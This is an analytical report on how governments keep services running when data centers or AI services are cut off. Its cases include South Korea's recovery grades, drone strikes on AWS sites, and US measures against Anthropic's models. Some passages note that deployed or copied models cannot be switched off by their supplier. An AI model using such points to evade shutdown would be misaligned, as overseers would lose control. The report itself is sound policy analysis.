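A government that rents servers in its own country from an American company is exposed mainly to orders the United States gives the company. Japan is close to this position, since its shared government cloud had only American suppliers until March 2026. A government whose servers are in the United States, like those behind most of Mexico's public web pages, is exposed to American control over both the supplier and the site.

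It can be hard to tell which group a government belongs to, as in Britain. AWS has a region in London, and Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office* asked why a failure in Virginia should affect HMRC. HMRC has blamed only "global issues" at AWS.

The Redshift defect was over by 9:20 British time, and AWS had fixed the problems with logging in to its management console by 9:25. Both were too early to explain the errors people reported at the Gateway from about 9:30. DynamoDB in Virginia did not fully recover until 10:40. The most likely explanation is therefore that something the Gateway depended on, perhaps at one of HMRC's contractors, stored data or ran programs in the Virginia region. HMRC may not have known this beforehand.

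The outage also began at 2:48 a.m. in Virginia, as the working day was starting in London. An American official who wanted to shut down an AI-hosting site in Virginia at the quietest time might choose that hour. Nobody would have warned the tax office unless the official had asked which foreign governments were using the site.

Foreign government systems are also less separated from public AI models than US agencies' systems are. AWS checks that GovCloud applicants are American, so a British ministry can't move there. If the United States shut down AWS's public regions to stop an AI model, foreign ministries there would lose their servers, while many US agencies in GovCloud could keep working.

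AI services can also make an agency depend on data centers in other countries. An agency that uses Azure OpenAI can have its requests processed in a single region, within a wider zone or anywhere in the world. In all three cases, its stored data stays in the region it chose. The wider options are more reliable because another region can take over when one is busy or broken. But an agency that uses them could meet a rule that its data must stay in the country and still rely on a model that runs abroad.

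One critic quoted by Computer Weekly wanted national control of important services, or at least a guarantee from AWS that British services would stay up. A domestic supplier would reduce the risk from foreign orders but could bring other risks, as UKCloud's customers discovered when that British company became insolvent. A guarantee from AWS would be easier to get and might well lead the company to remove hidden links to Virginia. It would protect much less against a deliberate cut, because AWS can't promise that the US government will never order it to cut off service.

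## What lets a government keep working when a data center is lost?

A tax office whose login page depends on one region can protect itself by running a copy elsewhere. Copies are expensive and a government has thousands of systems, so it has to decide which ones get a copy and how long the others may stay down. South Korea has been making these decisions since the Daejeon fire and has published much of its reasoning.

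### South Korea's four grades

In April 2026 the interior ministry issued a rule that sorts every public system into one of four grades and requires backups, recovery arrangements and drills depending on the grade. The ministry finished grading all 15,033 systems in August, according to 한's report for the trade site ZDNet Korea, *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편* (2026). The recovery times below come from 한's report on progress a year after the fire, *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (2026). The limits on data loss come from the February 2026 plan of the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

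| Grade | Systems | Longest outage (RTO) | Data that may be lost (RPO) | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, core national systems | 73 (0.5%) | 1 hour | None | Active-active |
| A2, essential public services | 157 (1.0%) | 3 to 12 hours | A few minutes' worth | Active-standby |
| A3, important administration | 671 (4.5%) | 1 to 5 days | A few minutes' worth | Live copy of the data, but no servers waiting |
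| A4, everything else | 14,132 (94.0%) | 3 weeks | No limit given | Off-site backup |

The committee's task force recommended that the standby site for an A2 system have at least 20 percent of the system ready. A welfare portal running on a fifth of its usual machines would be slow at busy times, but people could still apply for benefits while staff added machines.

A2 and A3 systems may lose the same amount of data, but an A3 system may be down for days longer. This makes sense because copying data to a distant disk is much cheaper than keeping servers ready to use it. A ministry can restore a document system on new servers a few days late, but it can't recreate the documents if every copy is lost.

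The three-week limit for A4 looks optimistic if a whole site fails at once. Nineteen days after the Daejeon fire began, fewer than half of the systems there were running. The National Health Insurance Service told the task force that it allows at least four weeks for any of its systems that it would have to restore from off-site backups. Restoring a single A4 system while the rest of the site is working should be much faster.

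The rules at the top of the scale are stricter than those for Korean banks, which must restore their core business within three hours, compared with 24 hours for insurers.

### Why counting users didn't work

The old grades depended heavily on how many agencies and people used a system. Some systems with few users were very important to the public, but they had low grades, so staff restored them late after the fire.

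The number of users shows how many people will notice an outage, but not how badly it will hurt them or whether they can do the same thing another way. If an office messenger used by thousands of officials stops, they can phone each other. The national system for managing organs, tissue and blood probably has far fewer users, but a patient waiting for a transplant may not have an alternative.

The task force still wanted to consider who uses a system and how often, but also how far the harm from an outage would spread, which other services depend on the system, and whether a substitute exists. By these standards, a small system that identifies people for many other services can deserve a higher grade than a popular website.

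Of the 73 A1 systems, 22 are for public safety, including the police emergency line, earthquake warnings and the control system for forest fires. Another 15 are for customs. The rest include Government24, resident registration and the main tax website.

Agencies applied for the grades they wanted, and a review committee raised some and lowered others. The review was needed because a high grade gets a system better protection, so every agency has a reason to ask for one. As a result, the final lists were much shorter than the task force had expected, with 73 A1 systems and 157 A2 systems instead of the 133 and 400 implied by its February roadmap.

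Some systems moved to a higher grade. The February plan gave the disease-control system as an example of A2 and budget accounting as an example of A3. By August, the disease-control system and the national budget and accounting system were both in A1. These changes seem reasonable, but they show how much the grades depend on judgment.

### What a second site costs

The February plan budgeted 212 billion won for 13 active-active systems, or about 16.3 billion won each. It budgeted 94 billion won to copy the storage of another 121 systems, or about 0.8 billion won each. Full active-active duplication therefore costs about 21 times as much per system as copying storage.

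Active-active arrangements are expensive even to design. The plan includes 29.1 billion won to design them for 42 systems, or about 0.7 billion each, which is nearly the cost of building a storage copy. Designs for 55 active-standby systems come to about 0.2 billion each.

The comparison probably overstates the difference for an average system, because the 13 include some of the government's largest. But much of the difference arises because active-active requires the second site to have enough machines to carry the full load and both sites to accept changes to the same records.

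Suppose a woman registers her new address through a server in Gongju while a clerk in Daejeon corrects the spelling of her name. The two databases have to agree on the order of the changes, or one change may overwrite the other. If the system must not lose any data when a site fails, neither site can confirm a change until the other has stored it.

This takes time, and the delay grows with distance. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a message takes at least half a millisecond to travel 50 kilometers and back. A program that makes 500 changes one after another would wait at least a quarter of a second. If the distance were 300 kilometers, it would wait at least 1.5 seconds. Engineers can reduce the delay by rewriting the program to send changes in groups, but rewriting a large old system is slow and risky.

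The interior ministry told the task force that recovery times approach zero when the second center is within 50 kilometers of the main one. *재난에도 행정서비스 '무중단'…행안부, 공공 DR 구축 시동* (한, 2026) reports that Daejeon and Gongju are about that far apart, but that the ministry's designers still had to look for ways around the distance and were considering changes to the programs and databases and faster ways to switch sites. A fire at one center would not reach another 50 kilometers away, but a war or a failure of the regional power grid may disable both.

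Cost explains why only 0.5 percent of systems are in A1. At 16.3 billion won each, fully duplicating all 693 systems that remained in Daejeon after the fire would cost about 11.3 trillion won. That is 32 times the highest estimate of the fire's damage, 351.1 billion won. Storage copies are cheaper, but would still cost about 540 billion won for all 693 systems.

The calculation is different for a few systems, because outages in a small share of systems can cause a large share of the harm. The 351.1 billion won is also only an estimate of one fire's cost, and it does not cover the deaths that could result if the police emergency line failed during a disaster.

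### Were the targets too strict or too lax?

The task force and the interior ministry proposed different recovery times in December 2025, and the task force's minutes record complaints from both sides. The ministry wanted the time limits to reflect distance, feasibility and cost. In January it argued that the task force's targets suited private clouds, where a customer can start new servers with a command. NIRS also has older systems that need their own equipment. To recover those, staff would have to choose a site, move machines there and reconnect everything.

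A task force member replied in February that the ministry's limits of 12 hours for standby systems and five days for storage copies were too long by cloud standards. The same member thought they were too short for older systems if the government had to buy new servers, because official purchasing takes longer. Both points can be right, because recovery time depends on the technology a system already uses, and a single limit for each grade doesn't account for that. The final ranges, such as 3 to 12 hours, look like a compromise, and the plan asks each agency to recover systems faster than the upper limit where it can.

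An institute that runs computing for local governments objected to a recovery time target of zero, calling instant recovery theoretical because even an active-active system has to redirect network traffic when a site fails. The final limit for A1 is one hour.

Other members worried about paying for too much protection. One wanted detailed reasons for each of the ten active-active systems planned for state-run centers. Another suggested limiting active-active operation to the functions that need it. For example, a postal system might need a second live copy of its parcel tracking but not of its annual statistics. The ministry answered that it would settle the list after the design work. A third member asked it to compare the cost of each recovery time with the harm from a longer outage. This is the right comparison, but the harm is much harder to estimate than the price of servers.

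### What South Korea has finished

Most of what the government has finished so far is inspection and classification. The larger construction projects come later.

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Move batteries out of Daejeon's server rooms | Finished in January 2026 |
| Inspect 1,459 computing facilities | Finished in March 2026 |
| Assign new grades | Finished in August 2026 |
| Build active-active arrangements for 13 systems | Due to start in October 2026 and finish by mid-2027 |
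| Copy the data of 121 other A1 to A3 systems in Daejeon to Gongju | By mid-2027, with servers to follow by 2028 |
| Copy the data of A1 to A3 systems in Gwangju and Daegu | By the end of 2027 |
| Close the Daejeon center | By 2030 |

The task force plans to protect A1 systems across the whole public sector by 2028, A2 systems by 2029 and the other two grades by 2030.

The February plan was to build recovery arrangements for the 13 and the 121 systems during 2026, but the schedule has already slipped. Until these are in place, another fire in Daejeon would still stop important services, though the separated batteries should make one less likely. The inspectors also found 56 facilities elsewhere whose lithium batteries did not meet the new separation rules. The ministry recommended repairs in May and says it will keep checking until they are done.

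Ten of the 13 active-active systems will run in Daejeon and Gongju. If Daejeon closes on time, the government will have to move the Daejeon half of each pair about three years after finishing it. Building the pairs now still seems worth the extra cost of moving them, because waiting for the new site would have left resident registration and the paramedics' system without a second site for even longer.

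On 1 October 2026, the government also ended NIRS's ten-year status as a type of agency run for performance and efficiency. 최 (2026), in *국정자원, '책임운영기관' 지정 10년 만에 해제…“성과·효율 대신 안전 강화”*, describes the change as a way to put safety and continuity first. It may help, because an agency that has to show savings will find it hard to justify idle standby servers, but the servers still need a budget.

### Moving systems to private clouds

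The February plan also divides data into three classes by secrecy. Classified data stays in government data centers, while sensitive and open data goes to private clouds. These classes are separate from the A1 to A4 grades, so a vital system can contain little secret data. Three of the 13 active-active systems, including a public safety app, will move to private clouds.

The ministry planned to move 50 systems out of Daejeon in 2026 and up to about 250 more in 2027, according to *공공시스템 민간 이전, 클라우드 큰장 열린다* (최, 2026). If it moves all of them, more than 40 percent of the systems there will have left by the end of 2027.

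This would spread the systems over more buildings and let them use existing zones and regions. It may also increase how much the government shares with AI models. In *[ET시선] 공공 클라우드 전환, 보안·개방 해법 찾아야* (2026), 최 writes that the move is also meant to give the government flexible infrastructure for adopting AI. So the same contracts that move a document system out of Daejeon could put it in a cloud where agencies run AI models.

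How much they would share is unclear. In December 2025 the ministry said the first three systems would go to clouds that the companies reserve for public bodies. Such a cloud could have its own servers but share a building, power supply or operating staff with the company's AI business. The government is also talking with KT, Naver and NHN Cloud about a replacement for the Daejeon center, so even its next state-run site could be in a building that one of these companies owns.

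Executives from Naver Cloud, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud sat on the task force that recommended using private technology and facilities first. They knew a lot about running data centers, which NIRS needed, but their employers stood to gain from the recommendation. The government should check it against independent estimates of cost and risk. The February plan does call for comparing the options of renting space in private centers and building a new state-owned one.

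A private cloud gives only partial protection against a deliberate shutdown. For systems without classified data, the task force suggested running live copies simultaneously in multiple zones of a main region and keeping a standby copy in another region. The standby copy could take over if the government shut down the main region, but not if the government shut down the entire cloud company.

### Drones over the Gulf

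Unlike South Korea's design, Amazon's has already faced a disaster. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

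The attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region at once. Spacing zones far enough apart to survive a fire offers much less protection against an enemy who knows where they are and has more than one drone.

AWS acknowledged damage to services that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that by 3 March AWS was advising customers to back up their data and move to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia.

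On 24 March AWS confirmed another disruption in Bahrain, and AFP journalists there could not open the government's portal for online procedures, according to Channels TV's *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). In April a second zone failed and the whole AWS Bahrain region went offline.

On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most customers in both countries had already moved, using backups where they had them. AWS did not name the customers that lost data, so it is unclear whether they included government bodies.

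Bahrain had had a warning in October 2025, when a global cloud disruption, probably the AWS outage in Virginia, affected a few government systems there. The Information & eGovernment Authority (2025) announced on 23 October, in *Digital Government Services are now operating normally after resolving the technical issue*, that everything was working again. Officials could have used that outage to find out which systems depended on AWS, but a copy of those systems in Bahrain would have helped little against the drones unless it was outside AWS's buildings.

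TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that local government agencies, banks and hospitals were often legally required to keep their data inside the country. They could not restart their services in a foreign region, so they had to wait for damaged sites to recover. These rules protect data from foreign courts and spies, but they also limit where a government can keep backups. In a small country, every permitted site may be within reach of the same attack.

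Iran said it carried out the Bahrain strike to learn what part such centers played in its enemies' military and intelligence work. Whether or not that was true, the damage affected users outside the military.

### Copies abroad and missing copies

Ukrainian law required certain government data to stay on servers in the country until parliament relaxed the rules about a week before the Russian invasion of February 2022. AWS then sent in suitcase-sized storage devices, which Ukrainian staff filled with data and sent back out. Officials also uploaded data over the network. By AWS's count, about 10 petabytes of public and private data had moved to its cloud by the end of 2022. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data center, according to Microsoft, but Ukraine's digital services largely kept working.

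An intruder with an administrator's permissions may be able to reach both a government's original data and a copy kept abroad. In December 2024, a cyberattack took down dozens of registers run by Ukraine's justice ministry, including those for property and marriages. The attackers claimed to have deleted backups in Poland too. The ministry took weeks to restore the registers.

In peacetime, Estonia arranged to keep copies of important registers in a data center in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg treats the premises much like an embassy, and its police may not enter without Estonia's permission. As far as is known, Estonia has never had to run its government from there, so the arrangement has not been tested in a real emergency. The site also depends on Luxembourg's electricity and network connections, which the agreement can't protect from a drone attack.

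In Indonesia, the problem was a lack of backups. On 20 June 2024, criminals encrypted data at a temporary national data center in Surabaya and demanded $8 million for the key. More than 200 public bodies lost services, and long lines formed at airport immigration desks. Officials admitted that 98 percent of the data in the center had no backup. Backups were optional, and agencies had often not paid for them.

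The immigration service moved to AWS and was working again within days, but many other bodies had to wait. The government refused to pay, and the attackers released a key anyway in early July. Indonesia was unprepared and was lucky to get the key. It would have needed the key much less if it had kept off-site backups that the attackers could not reach, like those South Korea now requires even for A4 systems.

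### Starting from what an agency has to do

American continuity rules are built around essential functions rather than computer systems, the basis of South Korea's rules. The 2017 version of Federal Continuity Directive 1 requires agencies to resume their essential functions within 12 hours of an emergency and sustain them for up to 30 days. An agency can meet the requirement with a second data center, or with other offices, other staff or paper. It must plan to hand its work to people elsewhere if its own leaders and staff are unavailable.

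The American approach avoids paying to duplicate a system whose work staff could do another way. It can also reveal systems that an agency needs but hasn't protected. If paying benefits requires a payment system, an identity check and a bank connection, an agency that protects only the payment system could still lose the ability to pay benefits.

A rule requiring backups cannot ensure that they work, and maintaining a backup can itself cause an outage. On 11 January 2023, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped domestic departures for about an hour and a half because its system for sending safety notices to pilots had failed. The agency said contractors had caused the failure by accidentally deleting files while repairing the link between the main database and its backup.

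In November 2023, during the war in Gaza, Israel's national digital agency surveyed 50 ministries and agencies and found gaps in their ability to keep working if they lost their server rooms. The agency began an action plan the following March. Israel's State Comptroller (2026), in *תשתיות תקשוב לאומיות*, found that the plan covered only some of the gaps and had no deadlines or budget.

The comptroller, who audits the government, also found that the emergency authority's reports to ministers did not reflect these gaps, so ministers could have believed that agencies were better prepared than they were. Three of the five units that supervise computer security in particular sectors collected reports from organizations without checking them. A parliamentary subcommittee kept parts of the audit secret for security reasons, so the public can't tell which services are most exposed.

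The comptroller recommended that agencies run a backup site for critical systems, practice switching to it once a year and test whether they can restore their backups. Recovery plans should also list which organizations depend on the agency and which it depends on. A list like that would have helped the Korean banks and local governments that had to find out for themselves which services the Daejeon fire had stopped.

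### Practicing without power

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-owned company that runs South Korea's nuclear plants, tests its recovery arrangements by cutting power to its entire headquarters building without warning. It decided it needed a second computing center after an earthquake in 2016 and a typhoon in 2022, and it aims to have its standby systems running within four hours.

An unannounced power cut can reveal problems that a meeting can't. Staff may find that the recovery instructions are stored on a server that has just lost power, or that the only person who knows a password is on vacation. The standby system may start but be unable to log anyone in because the identity service is still in the building without power. Equipment can fail too, and a realistic power test might have caught the misconfigured generator controller at Google's London site.

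In a drill, officials also have to decide when to switch to the backup site. If the main site is down for only ten minutes, switching may cause more trouble than waiting, because the two sites can end up with different versions of the same records. But officials who have never practiced may wait too long. South Korea's standard model for drills is supposed to include the criteria for this decision as well as the steps that follow.

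The company told the committee that such drills depend on the head of the organization, because they interrupt real services. Officials are blamed if a drill they order goes wrong, and if they skip it, there probably won't be a disaster that year. This is a good reason to make drills compulsory. South Korea now requires organizations with recovery systems to hold a realistic drill at least once a year.

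The company's account omits how long recovery took in its drills, so it is better evidence that a large organization can run such a test than that four hours is realistic. The National Health Insurance Service did report that its standby systems take an average of 1.5 hours to start, against a target of three hours. Realistic drills at NIRS would probably have shown well before the fire how limited its few recovery systems were.

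#### What staff can do on paper

Staff can do some work on paper during the hours or days before a computer system returns. A clerk can accept a paper application for benefits without looking anything up, but needs the register to issue a residence certificate. An office could prepare by keeping a recent, encrypted copy of the register that staff can read but not change. The copy would be slightly out of date, so someone who had moved that week might still have to wait.

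Using paper also leaves forms to be typed in later. An office that took 200 paper applications a day for 25 days, about the average length of an outage after the Daejeon fire, would have 5,000 forms. If each took five minutes to type in, one clerk working 40 hours a week would need more than ten weeks to clear them, while new applications kept arriving.

Staff who joined after an office went digital may never have done the work by hand. The office has to print the forms in advance, agree on which cases are urgent and make sure that other offices will accept handwritten documents. It can practice this for an afternoon without turning off any servers.

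## What happened when governments cut off computing they relied on?

In 2025 and 2026, governments cut off computing they used. Unlike the organizers of a drill, they did not know they could turn everything back on the same day. The US government banned its agencies from using one company's AI models, and later caused the same company to withdraw two newer models. The US Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack, and the Taliban cut Afghanistan's national fiber network. None of these cutoffs involved a large AI-hosting site, but each caused problems that cutting off such a site could also cause.

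### The ban on Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these facts as undisputed and is the source for much of what follows.

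In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would ban it as a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threat to compel supply suggests the Pentagon expected Claude to be hard to replace.

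On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

#### Which military systems used it

Public sources name few of these systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings until shortly before the ban. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, citing Reuters, reports that Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows that its developers had built with Claude. Two sources told CBS News that the military used Claude in its strikes on Iran, which began the weekend after Trump's order.

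When removing Claude, the Pentagon told officials to start with systems for critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). This doesn't establish that Claude ran in all of those systems, because the Pentagon may have wanted to check the most dangerous ones first.

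#### Days for civilian agencies, months for the military

Civilian agencies acted quickly. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service it provides to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March, three days after the order, it told employees to "understand dependencies" and look for alternatives.

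The court's account of these steps mentions no public service that stopped. The clearest loss was at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons. It told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Elsewhere, employees had probably used Claude mainly as an assistant and could do the same work more slowly without it.

The military's deadline for removing Anthropic's products moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the products removed within 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. She issued an almost identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. It is unclear how much of the software had been removed by then. Davies could grant exemptions,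 but only for mission-critical activities, according to CBS News.

Replacing one AI model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining users takes much longer. Developers of software built around Claude, such as Maven, would also have to retest their workflows, because a prompt that works well with Claude may get worse results from another model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and they presumably do the same for competing models.

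Contractors also had to certify that they had stopped using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. One person quoted by The Star expected many requests for waivers, because contractors may struggle to confirm that their software contains no open-source code from Anthropic.

#### What the military lost

There is no public measure of how much the ban harmed the military. A Pentagon official told Fortune that the department's leaders were alarmed to find themselves "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative." But within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon, so the military soon had an alternative.

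Contractors gave conflicting accounts. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to Defense News' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’*. Trade associations told the California court that members had lost contracts and that the ban had thrown their workflows "into disarray." Lockheed had reason to reassure its largest customer, and the associations were trying to persuade a judge to lift the ban. Both accounts could be accurate, since a contractor that had built a product around Claude would lose much more than one that used several models.

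Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to keep supplying the Pentagon with models at nominal cost, with support from the company's engineers, for as long as the transition took, according to The Washington Times (2026). A supplier that had gone bankrupt, or whose data centers the government had just closed, could not have made that offer.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, a judge blocked the ban on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order. Her injunction didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. This may explain why Davies's April memo, issued a week after the injunction, still ordered the removal but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk." On 27 August, the judge ruled that the government had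 unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public.

In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law, and on 25 September it upheld it, with one of the three judges dissenting. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with military technology during a war. If a government cut off a whole AI-hosting site, many of the company's customers could also claim harm, which might change the balance.

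#### Copies the supplier can't turn off

Evidence in the California case also showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is deployed on the Pentagon's own systems, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. A government therefore couldn't stop a model everywhere just by ordering the company to shut it down. Military administrators would have to find and remove the copies on their own networks, and the Pentagon gave them about six months to do that for Claude.

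The ban is weak evidence of how much damage shutting off a data center would do, because it left every data center running. The clouds the Pentagon rents through JWCC stayed available, and administrators could run another company's model on the same machines. The ban also let the military keep using Claude in a war while it prepared to stop. If officials believed a model was dangerous, they could hardly leave it in weapons-targeting software for six months.

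### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required the company to have a license to provide them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

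The government later allowed a release to specific "trusted partners," and it lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

It is unclear whether US agencies lost access. The restriction covered foreign nationals, so it would not have applied to most federal employees. But when Anthropic disabled the models for all users, agencies using them through Anthropic's own service probably lost access too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the letter when it issued it. Outsiders therefore couldn't check it for an exemption.

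Some agencies did stand to lose access to Mythos. According to April news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to deploy it, although this may have been an earlier version than the one in the June letter. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's products less than two months earlier. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was supposed to be removing those products. If the NSA ran Mythos on its own isolated network, it may have kept the model throughout June, because Anthropic could not have turned it off there.

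Any harm to agencies was probably small. The controls covered only two models, so users could switch to Anthropic's other models or to another company's.

The June withdrawal is the best evidence here that a government can quickly get a model out of public use. It took a letter and less than a day, and nobody had to find the right building or switch. But it worked because Anthropic still controlled the models and chose to comply. The letter would not have stopped a model that someone had already copied to other servers. The withdrawal also had no effect on the power or network of the sites that Anthropic used, so it can't show whether government systems would have survived a cut to those sites.

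Commerce had restricted access only for foreigners, but the withdrawal also cut off Americans because the service could not tell the two groups apart. An official who orders a cloud company to turn off the AI in a building could likewise cut off ordinary servers if the company has no quick way to separate them from the AI chips.

### A financial crimes bureau goes partly offline

American banks, casinos and brokers must report large cash transactions and suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that shares the reports with investigators. On 24 November 2026, FinCEN announced that intruders had gained access to "a limited subset of its systems" and that it had taken some systems offline as a precaution.

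FinCEN took working systems offline to protect them, just as staff in Daejeon shut down undamaged servers. Its filing website stayed up, though some services may have been unavailable. *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026) reports that FinCEN also kept a telephone hotline for banks that needed to get urgent information about suspicious activity to law enforcement.

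The service that stopped was the one institutions use to send reports automatically in batches. Constantin (2026) reported in *FinCEN hack* that filing providers noticed the failure on 18 November, six days before FinCEN disclosed the hack. FinCEN has not said whether the intrusion caused the failure. It could be part of the deliberate shutdown, damage from the hack or a separate fault, so the case is only partly evidence about a deliberate cut.

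FinCEN gave affected institutions until 30 December to file reports due between 18 November and 29 December. A report could therefore arrive up to 42 days late. Otto notes that the reports support criminal, tax and national security investigations, so late filing delays information that investigators use. A detective tracing stolen money in early December, for example, might find no report on an account that a bank had already flagged.

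The government lost time but probably few records. Banks still had to watch for suspicious transactions but could hold their reports until the batch service returned. A FinCEN spokesperson said there was no evidence that the intruders had breached the main databases of financial reports or company owners (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). FinCEN had not announced a full restoration by late November. The new deadline is a poor guide to when FinCEN expected to finish restoring its systems, because banks also need time to work through a backlog.

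Extending deadlines is one of the easiest ways to reduce the harm from an outage, but a government can do this only for duties that it imposes. It could give taxpayers another month after cutting off a data center. Emergency medical and missile warning systems, however, have to respond to events that the government can't delay. FinCEN's experience is therefore most relevant to tax, licensing and reporting systems. It also involved only a few systems at one bureau, whose employees presumably still had email, payroll and the rest of the Treasury's network. Cutting off a whole region might take those away at the same time.

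### Two days without a network in Afghanistan

In mid-September 2025, the Taliban began cutting fiber-optic internet in several northern provinces. Their supreme leader had ordered the restrictions to prevent "vice," according to AFP's *Error 404* (2025). At 5 p.m. on 29 September, the shutdown became national and extended to mobile phones. Connectivity fell to 1 percent of normal, according to data from the monitoring group NetBlocks cited in CADE's *Internet restored in Afghanistan after 48-hour shutdown*.

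The network came back at about 5 p.m. on 1 October, after 48 hours, according to the UN's *Out of reach* (2025). The Internet Society lists nine and a half days, apparently because it includes the earlier regional cuts.

A Taliban spokesman denied there had been a shutdown and blamed old fiber cables that needed replacing, RFE/RL reported. This is hard to believe, because worn cables don't fail across a whole country at the same hour and recover together two days later. Taliban officials had also said they were responsible for the earlier cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan*, and some telecommunications companies had warned their customers in advance.

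The state lost some of its most urgent services. CBS News (2025) reported that air traffic control systems went offline and flights stopped. AFP described paralyzed banks and chaotic hospitals. Officials presumably couldn't call each other on mobile phones, which would have made it harder to manage the disruption or find out how bad it was. There is no public list of the government systems that failed, so the full effect on the state is unknown.

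The Taliban had some warning that their own offices needed the network. After the regional cuts in September, they partly restored service in some provinces so that government offices, banks, consulates and UN offices could connect, while most people could not. If the national shutdown had similar exceptions, they did not protect air traffic control. The Taliban never explained why they restored the network. The harm to flights and banking is a plausible reason, but a dispute among Taliban leaders could also have ended the shutdown.

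This cut was far broader than isolating one data center, so a state that disconnected an AI-hosting site would probably lose less. But the same loss of connectivity might do more harm in a country such as South Korea, whose government does more of its work online. Mobile phone service stopped along with the fiber, and this finding applies more generally because calls travel over the same cables once they reach a tower.

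### How the four cuts compare

| Case | What was cut | Who decided | What the state lost | How long it lasted | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Claude, 2026 | One company's AI models | The president and the defense secretary | Civilian agencies lost Claude within days; the military had to replace it | 27 days until a court blocked the ban; the Pentagon continued its removal | Partial; a second designation still stood in November |
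| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Two AI models | The Commerce Department restricted foreign users; Anthropic disabled the models for everyone | Unclear, probably little | 19 days | Full |
| FinCEN, 2026 | Some systems at one bureau | FinCEN, after a hack | Timely reports from some banks | Unclear; batch filing failed on 18 November | Not announced by late November |
| Afghanistan, 2025 | The national fiber network | The Taliban, who denied it | Air traffic control and mobile phones, among other services | 48 hours | Full |

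The cuts that lasted longest left users another way to work. The Pentagon had six months, possible exemptions and other companies' models. FinCEN's filers had a website, a hotline and a later deadline. The Afghan shutdown left almost everyone without an alternative, and it ended after two days. Governments may reverse a cut sooner when users have no substitute, because those users have the strongest reason to demand the service back. Four cases can't establish this, especially since the June withdrawal ended after 19 days even though other models were available.

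In the three American cases, the substitutes also ran on computers that the government had not cut off. A federal employee who lost Claude could open another company's chatbot, and a bank whose batch filing failed could use FinCEN's website. If the government had instead cut off a cloud region that hosted Claude, the other chatbot and the website might have stopped too. A service and its substitutes did not fail together in any of the four cases. The AWS outage of October 2025 came closer to that, but it lasted only hours.

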